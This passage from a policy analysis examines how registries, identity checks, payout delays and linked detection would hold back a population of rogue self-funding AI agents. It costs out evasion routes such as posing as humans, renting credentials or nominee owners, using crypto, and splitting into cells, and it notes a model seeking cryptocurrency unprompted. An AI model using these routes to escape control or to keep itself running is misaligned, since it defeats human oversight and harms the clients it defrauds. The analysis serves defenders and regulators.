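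*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls the European duty a first step towards registering agents, but the duty covers a product that a provider puts on the market and doesn't record who is using each copy. New York's register is even further from registering individual agents, since it covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

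China's plans are the broadest. In May, three government bodies issued guidelines on agents (Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026)). City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* adds that the authorities plan a national registration platform, and that sectors such as healthcare will face mandatory standards and filing requirements. A national standard for connecting agents followed in June, with a section on identity codes (Anews' *China designing identity management system for AI agents* (2026)). These measures would let every agent have an ID but do not yet require every bank to demand one, and it is unclear whether China will add that requirement.

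Estonia, by contrast, has narrowed its proposal. In June its prime minister approved a plan for "an AI personal identification code" that would limit what an agent could do for a person or company (ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026)). By autumn the draft covered only private individuals, with one agent each. The responsible minister stressed that it would create no obligation for any person or service provider (ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*).

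Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, still called the draft dangerous. It objected that registration is worthless unless the agent also gets a way to log in and sign that is as secure as a citizen's ID card. Without that, a company could see from the registry that an agent acts for somebody, but could not tell whether the software contacting it was that agent. The minister replied that a working group was developing the technology in parallel, and that the state could drop the plan if it proved too difficult.

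### Hosting customers and domain owners

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have had to record each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. Commerce had not finalised the rule when the administration changed in January 2025 and does not appear to have done so since, so there is no record of compliance.

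Hosting companies have no general duty to identify customers as banks do, and the proposal would have closed part of this large gap. But it covered only foreigners. A rogue agent has no nationality and would have had good reason to claim to be American. To know whom the rule covered, a cloud company would have had to verify every customer's nationality.

The European Union's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires companies that register web domains to collect the owner's name, email address and phone number and to have procedures for verifying these details. The requirement matters for agents because an operator that signs its agents' requests publishes the key on its own domain.

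However, the directive leaves the method of verification open, and its preamble suggests checking at least one way to contact the owner. An agent with a working email address might pass such a check under an invented name, unless national law or the registrar demands more. Many EU countries were also late to adopt the directive. They had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them for not having fully done so.

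Like the cloud proposal, a registry of agents might never take effect. If it did, the identity check might be so weak that an email address would satisfy it.

### A company whose owner walks away

Suppose Marta is paid to found a company. She passes every identity check, registers the company as the principal of an AI agent, hands over the passwords and stops opening her mail. The registry lists a real company with a real owner. The agent can rent servers and invoice clients in the company's name, and no one can tell from the registry that it is unsupervised.

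The agent might not need Marta's name for long. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law lets software control a company with no owners. The company would be a legal person, although the software would not. A person founds a limited liability company as its only member and signs an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which says the company will do whatever the software decides. The person then resigns. Under a model law that several states have adopted, a company without members dissolves after 90 days, but Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this.

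Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied in 2018 that this misreads the statutes and that courts would be unlikely to accept a company designed to have nobody in it. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought that companies run by algorithms were feasible and dangerous. He doubted that any one state could stop them, because states and countries compete for company registrations and an algorithm could choose the most permissive one.

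Either way, Bayern's argument reveals a loophole in requiring "a registered person or company". If any company qualifies, an agent can be registered under its own company. To close the loophole, the registry would have to ask which human owns or controls the company, as banks already do. A company with no members would fail this check, but Marta's company would pass because she is still its owner on paper.

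Some legal scholars think a registered company could be enough. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", companies that AI agents would run and that a public registry would tie to known humans. The registry would not need to count copies of an agent, because any number of them could act through one company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents need resources, above all computing power, and that a court can seize whatever a registered company owns.

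In Marta's case, a court could seize the money in the company's bank account without finding her, but it could take no more than the balance. An agent that moved its earnings to a cryptocurrency wallet every evening would risk losing one day's income, unless hosting companies accepted payment only from registered companies.

Delaware may soon test such a company. In July 2026 its secretary of state and the head of Norm AI, a software company, announced a draft law for companies managed by an AI agent. WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* says each would have a single member, either a person or another company, who must keep it adequately funded. The member would be liable for the company's debts only if they failed to fund it or used it for fraud or to break the law. The companies would also have to tell business partners that they are dealing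 with an autonomous entity, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). The legislature returns in January 2027.

Under those rules, Marta would lose her protection if she let the company run short of money. That should deter a nominee with a house and savings, but it would do little to deter one who had nothing to lose or lived abroad. Arab 48 (2026) reports that the authorities could also suspend the company or ask a court to dissolve it, neither of which would require finding Marta. Critics worry more about owners who stay. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that one law professor told the Financial Times the most likely result was "an overly generous liability shield".

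A registry could catch an absent owner by asking for a new identity check at regular intervals. If it asks every $m$ months and allows $g$ months to respond, and Marta is equally likely to leave at any time, the registration outlives her departure by an average of

$$\frac{m}{2} + g$$

months. With a yearly check and two months to respond, the agent would keep its registration for about eight months. A monthly check with one week to respond would cut this to about three weeks, but every honest owner would have to pass 12 checks a year.

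Repeat checks work only when the owner has gone. If the agent paid Marta a little each time, she could pass every check without knowing what the company did. Even honest owners may do little more than pass the checks. ERR News describes an Estonian e-resident who has Claude deal with the tax authority and manage bank accounts, while he only occasionally enters a code.

### Agents that pose as people

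Critics of registration often object that it binds only honest agents, because an agent willing to forge a passport will not register voluntarily. The reply is that a duty to refuse unregistered agents binds companies, so it doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. An unregistered agent would also stand out if most honest agents registered.

This reply assumes that the company knows it is dealing with an agent. A rogue agent can leave out the identifier and sign up as a person. A company that can't tell the difference has to either let everyone who claims to be human skip the registry, which lets the agent in, or demand identification from everyone, which ends anonymous accounts for people. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that people may have to prove they are not agents.

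Proof of personhood offers a middle option. A company could ask humans for an anonymous credential and agents for a registered principal, and refuse anyone who had neither. A rogue agent would then have to rent a credential or a principal. People without a credential would also be refused, so the company would need another way to admit them.

The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* opposes broad identity checks on customers of AI services. It warns that the checks would expose private information and hinder speech, and that companies might avoid useful security research because the government could treat routine work as risky. It recommends trying higher penalties, better enforcement and better security practices first. Better security would also help against a rogue agent, but higher penalties would not, because there is nobody to punish.

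Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's proposed AI Agent Accountability Act, announced in October 2026, could also make the companies that build or run agents liable when those agents hack somebody, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). A victim might then have someone to sue even if the agent had no principal, provided investigators could work out whose model it was. The bill would not stop such an agent from opening an account.

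### Companies outside the system

Some companies will not join a registry, and an agent needs only one company of each kind that it can use. In response, Hadfield proposes making registration a condition of access to a country's market. In her parallel proposal for AI models, business customers would also have to verify that a model is registered, which would put pressure on foreign developers. If an agent's clients had the same duty, a foreign hosting company would be less useful to the agent, because it could rent a server there but would struggle to sell its work.

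An agent shut out of ordinary payments could still use cryptocurrency. Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits on ordinary payments could push agents towards it, and they consider wider identity checks across the economy burdensome and hard to apply uniformly. They suggest that AI companies train their models not to use cryptocurrency unless a human has told them to. A model that escaped would retain this training, but training did not stop Mythos 5 from looking for cryptocurrency without being asked.

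Registration could also give more power to companies that decide which agents can use their sites. Amazon already blocks rival shopping agents, and if it could choose which registrations to accept, it would have another justification for refusing them. Registration fees would also burden small developers more than large companies. At a hypothetical $100 per agent, a hobbyist with ten agents would pay $1,000.

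Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft would give registered agents a right of access to platforms with more than 50 million American customers. These platforms could not unreasonably block an agent that a customer had authorised (Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*). They would also have to offer fair and nondiscriminatory terms, and agents would owe legal duties of loyalty to their users (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). The right of access would give honest developers a reason to register. An ownerless agent would not gain this right, because the draft covers only agents that a user has expressly authorised.

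## What the controls would cost a rogue agent population

An agent that needs only one account has some way past a registry of principals, as it does with most of the other controls. A large population of agents has a harder problem because services keep suspending its accounts and it has to keep replacing them. Its costs depend on both the price of opening an account and how long each account lasts.

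The table lists the best available price or success figure for each way of bypassing a control. The figures come from different years and very different tests, so they are mainly useful as order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Control | Forge | Rent | Steal | Avoid | Accounts it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | 60% of trials on reCAPTCHA v2 | $0.001 a puzzle (2010) | Skips the check | No figure | Email, social media, code hosting |
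| Phone code | No figure | $0.08 a code for Facebook, of which 21% to over 90% work | Skips the check | Mythos 5 found one lax email provider | Email, messaging, social media |
| Document and selfie | $15 for a document picture; 2.8% of face swaps pass | Helpers took about 1% to 14% of wages | Skips the check until the company repeats it | A self-held crypto wallet is free | Bank, payment, freelance |
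| Proof of personhood | No known success at scale | $6 to $57 a year (estimate from Idena) | No figure | Optional almost everywhere | A few dating, video and software services |
| National digital identity | No known success | No price; Estonia invalidated about 0.4% of cards in 2024 | No figure | Companies still accept older checks | Bank, company, government services |
| Registered principal | Untested | No price | Untested | Pose as a human, or use a company outside the registry | None yet |

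The cost of stealing looks similar in every row. The cost of renting varies most, from a tenth of a cent for a person to solve one puzzle to a share of the wages for a person who stays involved for months.

### The daily bill for 10,000 accounts

Suppose a population of agents opens $r$ accounts a day and each account lasts $L$ days on average. Once openings and suspensions balance, the number of working accounts is

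$$N = rL$$

To hold $N$ accounts, the agents must therefore open $N/L$ a day. If each costs $c$, the daily bill is

$$B = \frac{Nc}{L}$$

The figures in the next two examples are assumptions. If accounts cost $0.40 each and last seven days, the agents must open about 1,429 a day to keep 10,000 running, which costs $571 a day, or about six cents per account. If the agents instead rent 10,000 accounts from people at $100 a month each, they pay about $33,333 a day, or $3.33 per account.

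The supply of cheap phone verifications would not limit a rogue agent population. The University of Cambridge found that vendors keep millions of them in stock for British and American numbers alone.

In the formula, halving the lifetime $L$ costs the agents as much as doubling the price $c$. Services have sometimes raised the price. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) found in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* that Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost 56% more on the underground market. Sellers of Facebook accounts charged $0.10 without phone verification and $0.45 to $1.50 with it. But once a service has added a phone check, it can't easily raise the price of the codes. Bulk buyers paid 10 to 15 cents per phone verification at the time, and a code for Facebook now averages eight cents.

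### Comparing the bill with earnings

The hypothetical agent in the earlier payout example earned $25 a day and spent $20 on computing. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites two similar figures. One agent reportedly made about $200 in a week, or about $29 a day, by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. The maker of one model reports running costs of about $1 an hour, or $24 for a day of continuous running. These figures describe different systems, and the first comes from a LinkedIn post, so they show only that the example isn't absurd.

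If 10,000 agents each earn a surplus of $5 a day, together they clear $50,000. Cheap accounts would cost each agent six cents a day, about 1% of its surplus, while rented accounts would cost $3.33, or two-thirds. Qu and colleagues' break-even condition requires revenue to cover inference, tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and retries, but it has no term for accounts, which matters mainly when they are rented.

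Even $5 may be too much to expect. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which a leading agent succeeded on 2.5% of freelance projects. But stronger models have appeared since, and an agent could choose only the kinds of work it does well.

Lifetime matters more than price once a platform holds back wages. Suppose the platform pays after $D$ days, keeps any unpaid wages when it suspends an account, and is equally likely to suspend the account on any day. A day's wages $w$ then have a chance of $\exp(-D/L)$ of reaching the agent. To cover a daily computing bill of $b$, the agent needs

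$$w \exp(-D/L) \ge b, \quad \text{so} \quad L \ge \frac{D}{\ln(w/b)}$$

If an agent earns $25 a day and spends $20 a day, its account has to last an average of about nine days to cover those expenses when the platform pays after two days, and about 63 days when it pays after 14. If the account lasts seven days on average and the platform pays after two, the agent collects an average of $18.79 a day and loses money even if the account was free. Email accounts hold no wages, so payment delays don't affect them.

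### How long fake accounts last

Companies publish how many accounts they suspend but rarely how old those accounts were. Thomas and colleagues bought about 121,000 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants in 2012 and 2013, at a median price of four cents each. The merchants typically kept accounts for 31 days before selling them, and one sold accounts that were almost a year old.

Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed dormant. It suspended 57% of those from sellers on one freelance site, who took the least care to make their accounts look unrelated, and 5% of those from web shops. Twitter mostly looked for spam, so an account that sent none could last a long time. But a rogue agent has to use its accounts, which gives a service more activity to examine.

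The formula $N = rL$ gives a rough lifetime for fake accounts on Facebook, where $N$ is the number of fake accounts, $r$ is the number removed per day and $L$ is their average lifetime in days. Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee that it acted against about 1.1 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025, or 12 million a day. In a report under the European code on disinformation, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people in that quarter. Assuming that two billion people use Facebook each day, that is 100 million fake accounts, which last about eight days on average. The previous quarter's figures, 692 million removals and 4%, give about 11 days.

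This average probably combines many accounts that Facebook removes almost immediately with others that survive for months. It also leaves out fake accounts that nobody used that day, and including them would make the average longer. An agent that knew how to make its accounts last for months would pay much less.

Meta also says its systems found 99.9% of these accounts before any user reported them. That figure covers only accounts Meta acted against, so it excludes fakes that nobody noticed. The quarterly total varied between 687 million and 1.4 billion within a year, which may reflect how many accounts spammers tried to open as much as how well Meta caught them.

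Google's success is just as hard to judge from its figures. It suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025, down from 39.2 million in 2024, according to EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers*. Google says advertiser verification and more precise AI enforcement cut wrongful suspensions by 80%, so the lower total doesn't necessarily mean that more bad advertisers got through. Google also banned more than 80,000 developer accounts from its app store in 2025 (Google, 2026).

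PPC Land lists payment history, web domain age and account activity patterns among the signals Google uses to review ads. A new agent would do badly on the first two. This helps explain the high prices DomainTools found for advertising accounts that Google already trusts.

### Linked detection

Copies of one agent run the same model, probably with the same tools and instructions. They may choose similar usernames, fill in forms in the same order and write to clients in the same style. A service that discovers one copy can use these patterns to search for the others, which is known as linked detection.

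Thomas and colleagues showed how much this can achieve when they used their purchases as samples:

1. They grouped each merchant's accounts by naming pattern, such as a first name followed by random letters and digits.
2. They added traces of automation from the sign-up process. One merchant's software submitted the form within a second of receiving it, and many programs skipped steps that people usually take, such as viewing the tutorial.
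3. They searched every account registered on Twitter in the previous year for these combinations, and found several million matches.

Twitter then disabled an estimated 95% of the merchants' accounts. The researchers immediately bought 14,067 more and found that 90% were already suspended. Merchants had not raised their prices appreciably, but because only one in ten accounts worked, a working account effectively cost about $0.40 instead of $0.04. Two weeks later, 54% of newly bought accounts were suspended, which put the effective price at about $0.09. The merchants recovered quickly because the researchers' detector worked on past registrations and was not yet running at sign-up.

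A population of agents is also easier to discover than a single agent. Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance per day of making a mistake that attracts an investigator (an invented figure). A single agent would go about 27 years on average before attracting one, while a population of 10,000 would attract one about once a day. If the agents all shared the same habits, any of those investigations could expose the other agents.

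If a platform discovered and suspended 95% of 10,000 cheap accounts, replacing them would cost the agents $3,800, but they would lose far more in unpaid wages. If each account earned $25 a day, a platform that pays after two days would be holding $475,000 from the suspended accounts, and one that pays after 14 days would be holding $3.3 million.

Sudden losses also complicate Qu and colleagues' criterion for persistence, which is that agents start new copies faster than others shut them down. A population could meet this criterion on average and still die out if one discovery led to the loss of every account it used to pay for hosting.

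The agents could protect themselves by splitting into small cells with different software, suppliers and habits. With 100 cells of 100 agents, they might lose only 100 accounts to one discovery. But keeping the cells separate is difficult. The accounts of one merchant in the Twitter study matched the patterns of nine others, probably because the merchants shared software or resold each other's stock. Cells that bought accounts from such merchants would be linked without knowing it.

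Meta uses a similar approach against covert influence campaigns. It removed six networks with a total of about 1,450 Facebook accounts and 704 Instagram accounts, or roughly 360 accounts per network. These numbers are tiny compared with 1.1 billion, but each removal eliminated a whole operation.

### Moving to laxer services

The formula treats $c$ as one price, but agents can choose where to open accounts. A stricter check at one service raises their costs only until another service becomes cheaper. Meta (2026) reports the same pattern among human scammers, and says that disruption displaces threats but rarely eliminates them. While authorities and companies put sustained pressure on scam compounds in Southeast Asia, similar operations appeared in new countries.

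Displacement can still help defenders. If nine of ten hosting companies checked identity and the whole agent population moved to the tenth, other sites could challenge all traffic from that company. Its honest customers would suffer too, which would pressure it to add its own identity check.

A small population largely avoids these problems. A single agent with one durable account spends almost nothing, has no copies that could expose it, and can wait to be paid. Qu and colleagues argue on similar grounds that central control over hosting and payments affects the "prevalence, not existence" of self-funding agents. This seems right as long as at least one adequate hosting company accepts cryptocurrency without asking for a name. They also warn that a few such agents could do disproportionate harm, as some early malware did.

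### How suspensions affect honesty

An account on a freelance platform gains value as it collects good reviews. In Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, this is what keeps an agent honest if no accountable person stands behind it. In simplified form, let $G$ be what the agent could gain by cheating a client once, $V$ the value of carrying on with its current account, $V_0$ the value of starting again and $\kappa$ the direct cost of the restart. Cheating pays if

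$$G > (V - V_0) + \kappa$$

Suppose a client has paid an agent $200 in advance, a new account costs $0.40, and rebuilding its reputation would cost the agent $150 in lost earnings. The agent does better by keeping the $200 and disappearing. A $100 deposit that the platform could confiscate would reverse this, though Gatta and colleagues note that deposits also make honest work more expensive.

In the model, mass suspension might shrink the population while making the remaining agents more likely to defraud clients. If an agent expects to lose its account next week, $V$ is low and it has little reason to deliver good work.

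### Lenders and wrongful suspensions

The $100 rent in the example assumes that enough people would lend their accounts at that price. If platforms permanently banned each lender after an average of 30 days, the agent population would need about 120,000 lenders a year. Recruiters would sign up the most willing people first, and would presumably have to pay more to persuade people with more to lose. The formula therefore understates the cost of renting accounts for a large population, but not for an agent with a single loyal lender.

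Suspending honest accounts hurts defenders, which limits how short they can make $L$. Suppose a platform has 100 million honest accounts and 10,000 rogue ones. A rule that catches 95% of the rogue accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones would suspend 9,500 rogue accounts and 100,000 honest ones, so more than nine in ten suspensions would be wrong.

Thomas and colleagues did much better because they had large samples of the accounts they were looking for. They estimate that about 58 in every million suspensions were of honest users, counting only people who appealed. An investigator who had discovered a single rogue agent would start with far less data.

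Mistakes also become more frequent when automated systems fail. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful content removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, received more than 750 public comments on its first case about a permanent account ban, according to its *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*. It upheld the ban but asked for clear rules and a fair appeal process. Appeals help honest users, but 93% of the Twitter accounts that asked for reinstatement were fraudulent.

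### Keeping agents out, slowing them down and tracing them

A control might keep every rogue agent out, slow the growth of a rogue population, or leave evidence that helps investigators. The ratings below are judgments based on the cases and calculations so far.

| Control | Keeping every agent out | Slowing growth | Leaving evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Phone code | Poor, except against an agent with no money | Fair where SIM cards are expensive | Fair, if the vendor keeps records |
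| Document and selfie | Fair against an agent acting alone | Good | Good, unless the identity is stolen |
| Proof of personhood | Fair, if the service requires it | Good with a limit per person | Poor, by design |
| National digital identity | Fair, if the service accepts nothing else | Good | Good, because it names the lender |
| Registered principal | Fair, if companies must refuse others | Good | Good, though it may name an absent owner |
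| Payout delay | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Linked detection | Poor | Good | Good |

No control is rated "good" in the first column because an agent needs only one helper or one lax service to get around it. Identity checks come closest. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) singles out identity verification as an obstacle for models that try to replicate themselves without help, though the result it cites comes from simulated tests of older models.

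CAPTCHAs might deserve a better rating for slowing growth. When Twitter required one, 92% of the merchants' registration attempts failed, but they kept trying and still registered thousands of accounts.

The second and third aims can conflict. Suspending an account as soon as it is discovered shortens its lifetime and keeps wages from reaching the agent. But leaving it open for a few days lets an investigator see which servers it connects from, who receives its money and which other accounts it contacts. That could expose a whole cell, but the agents might harm somebody in the meantime or notice that they are being watched.
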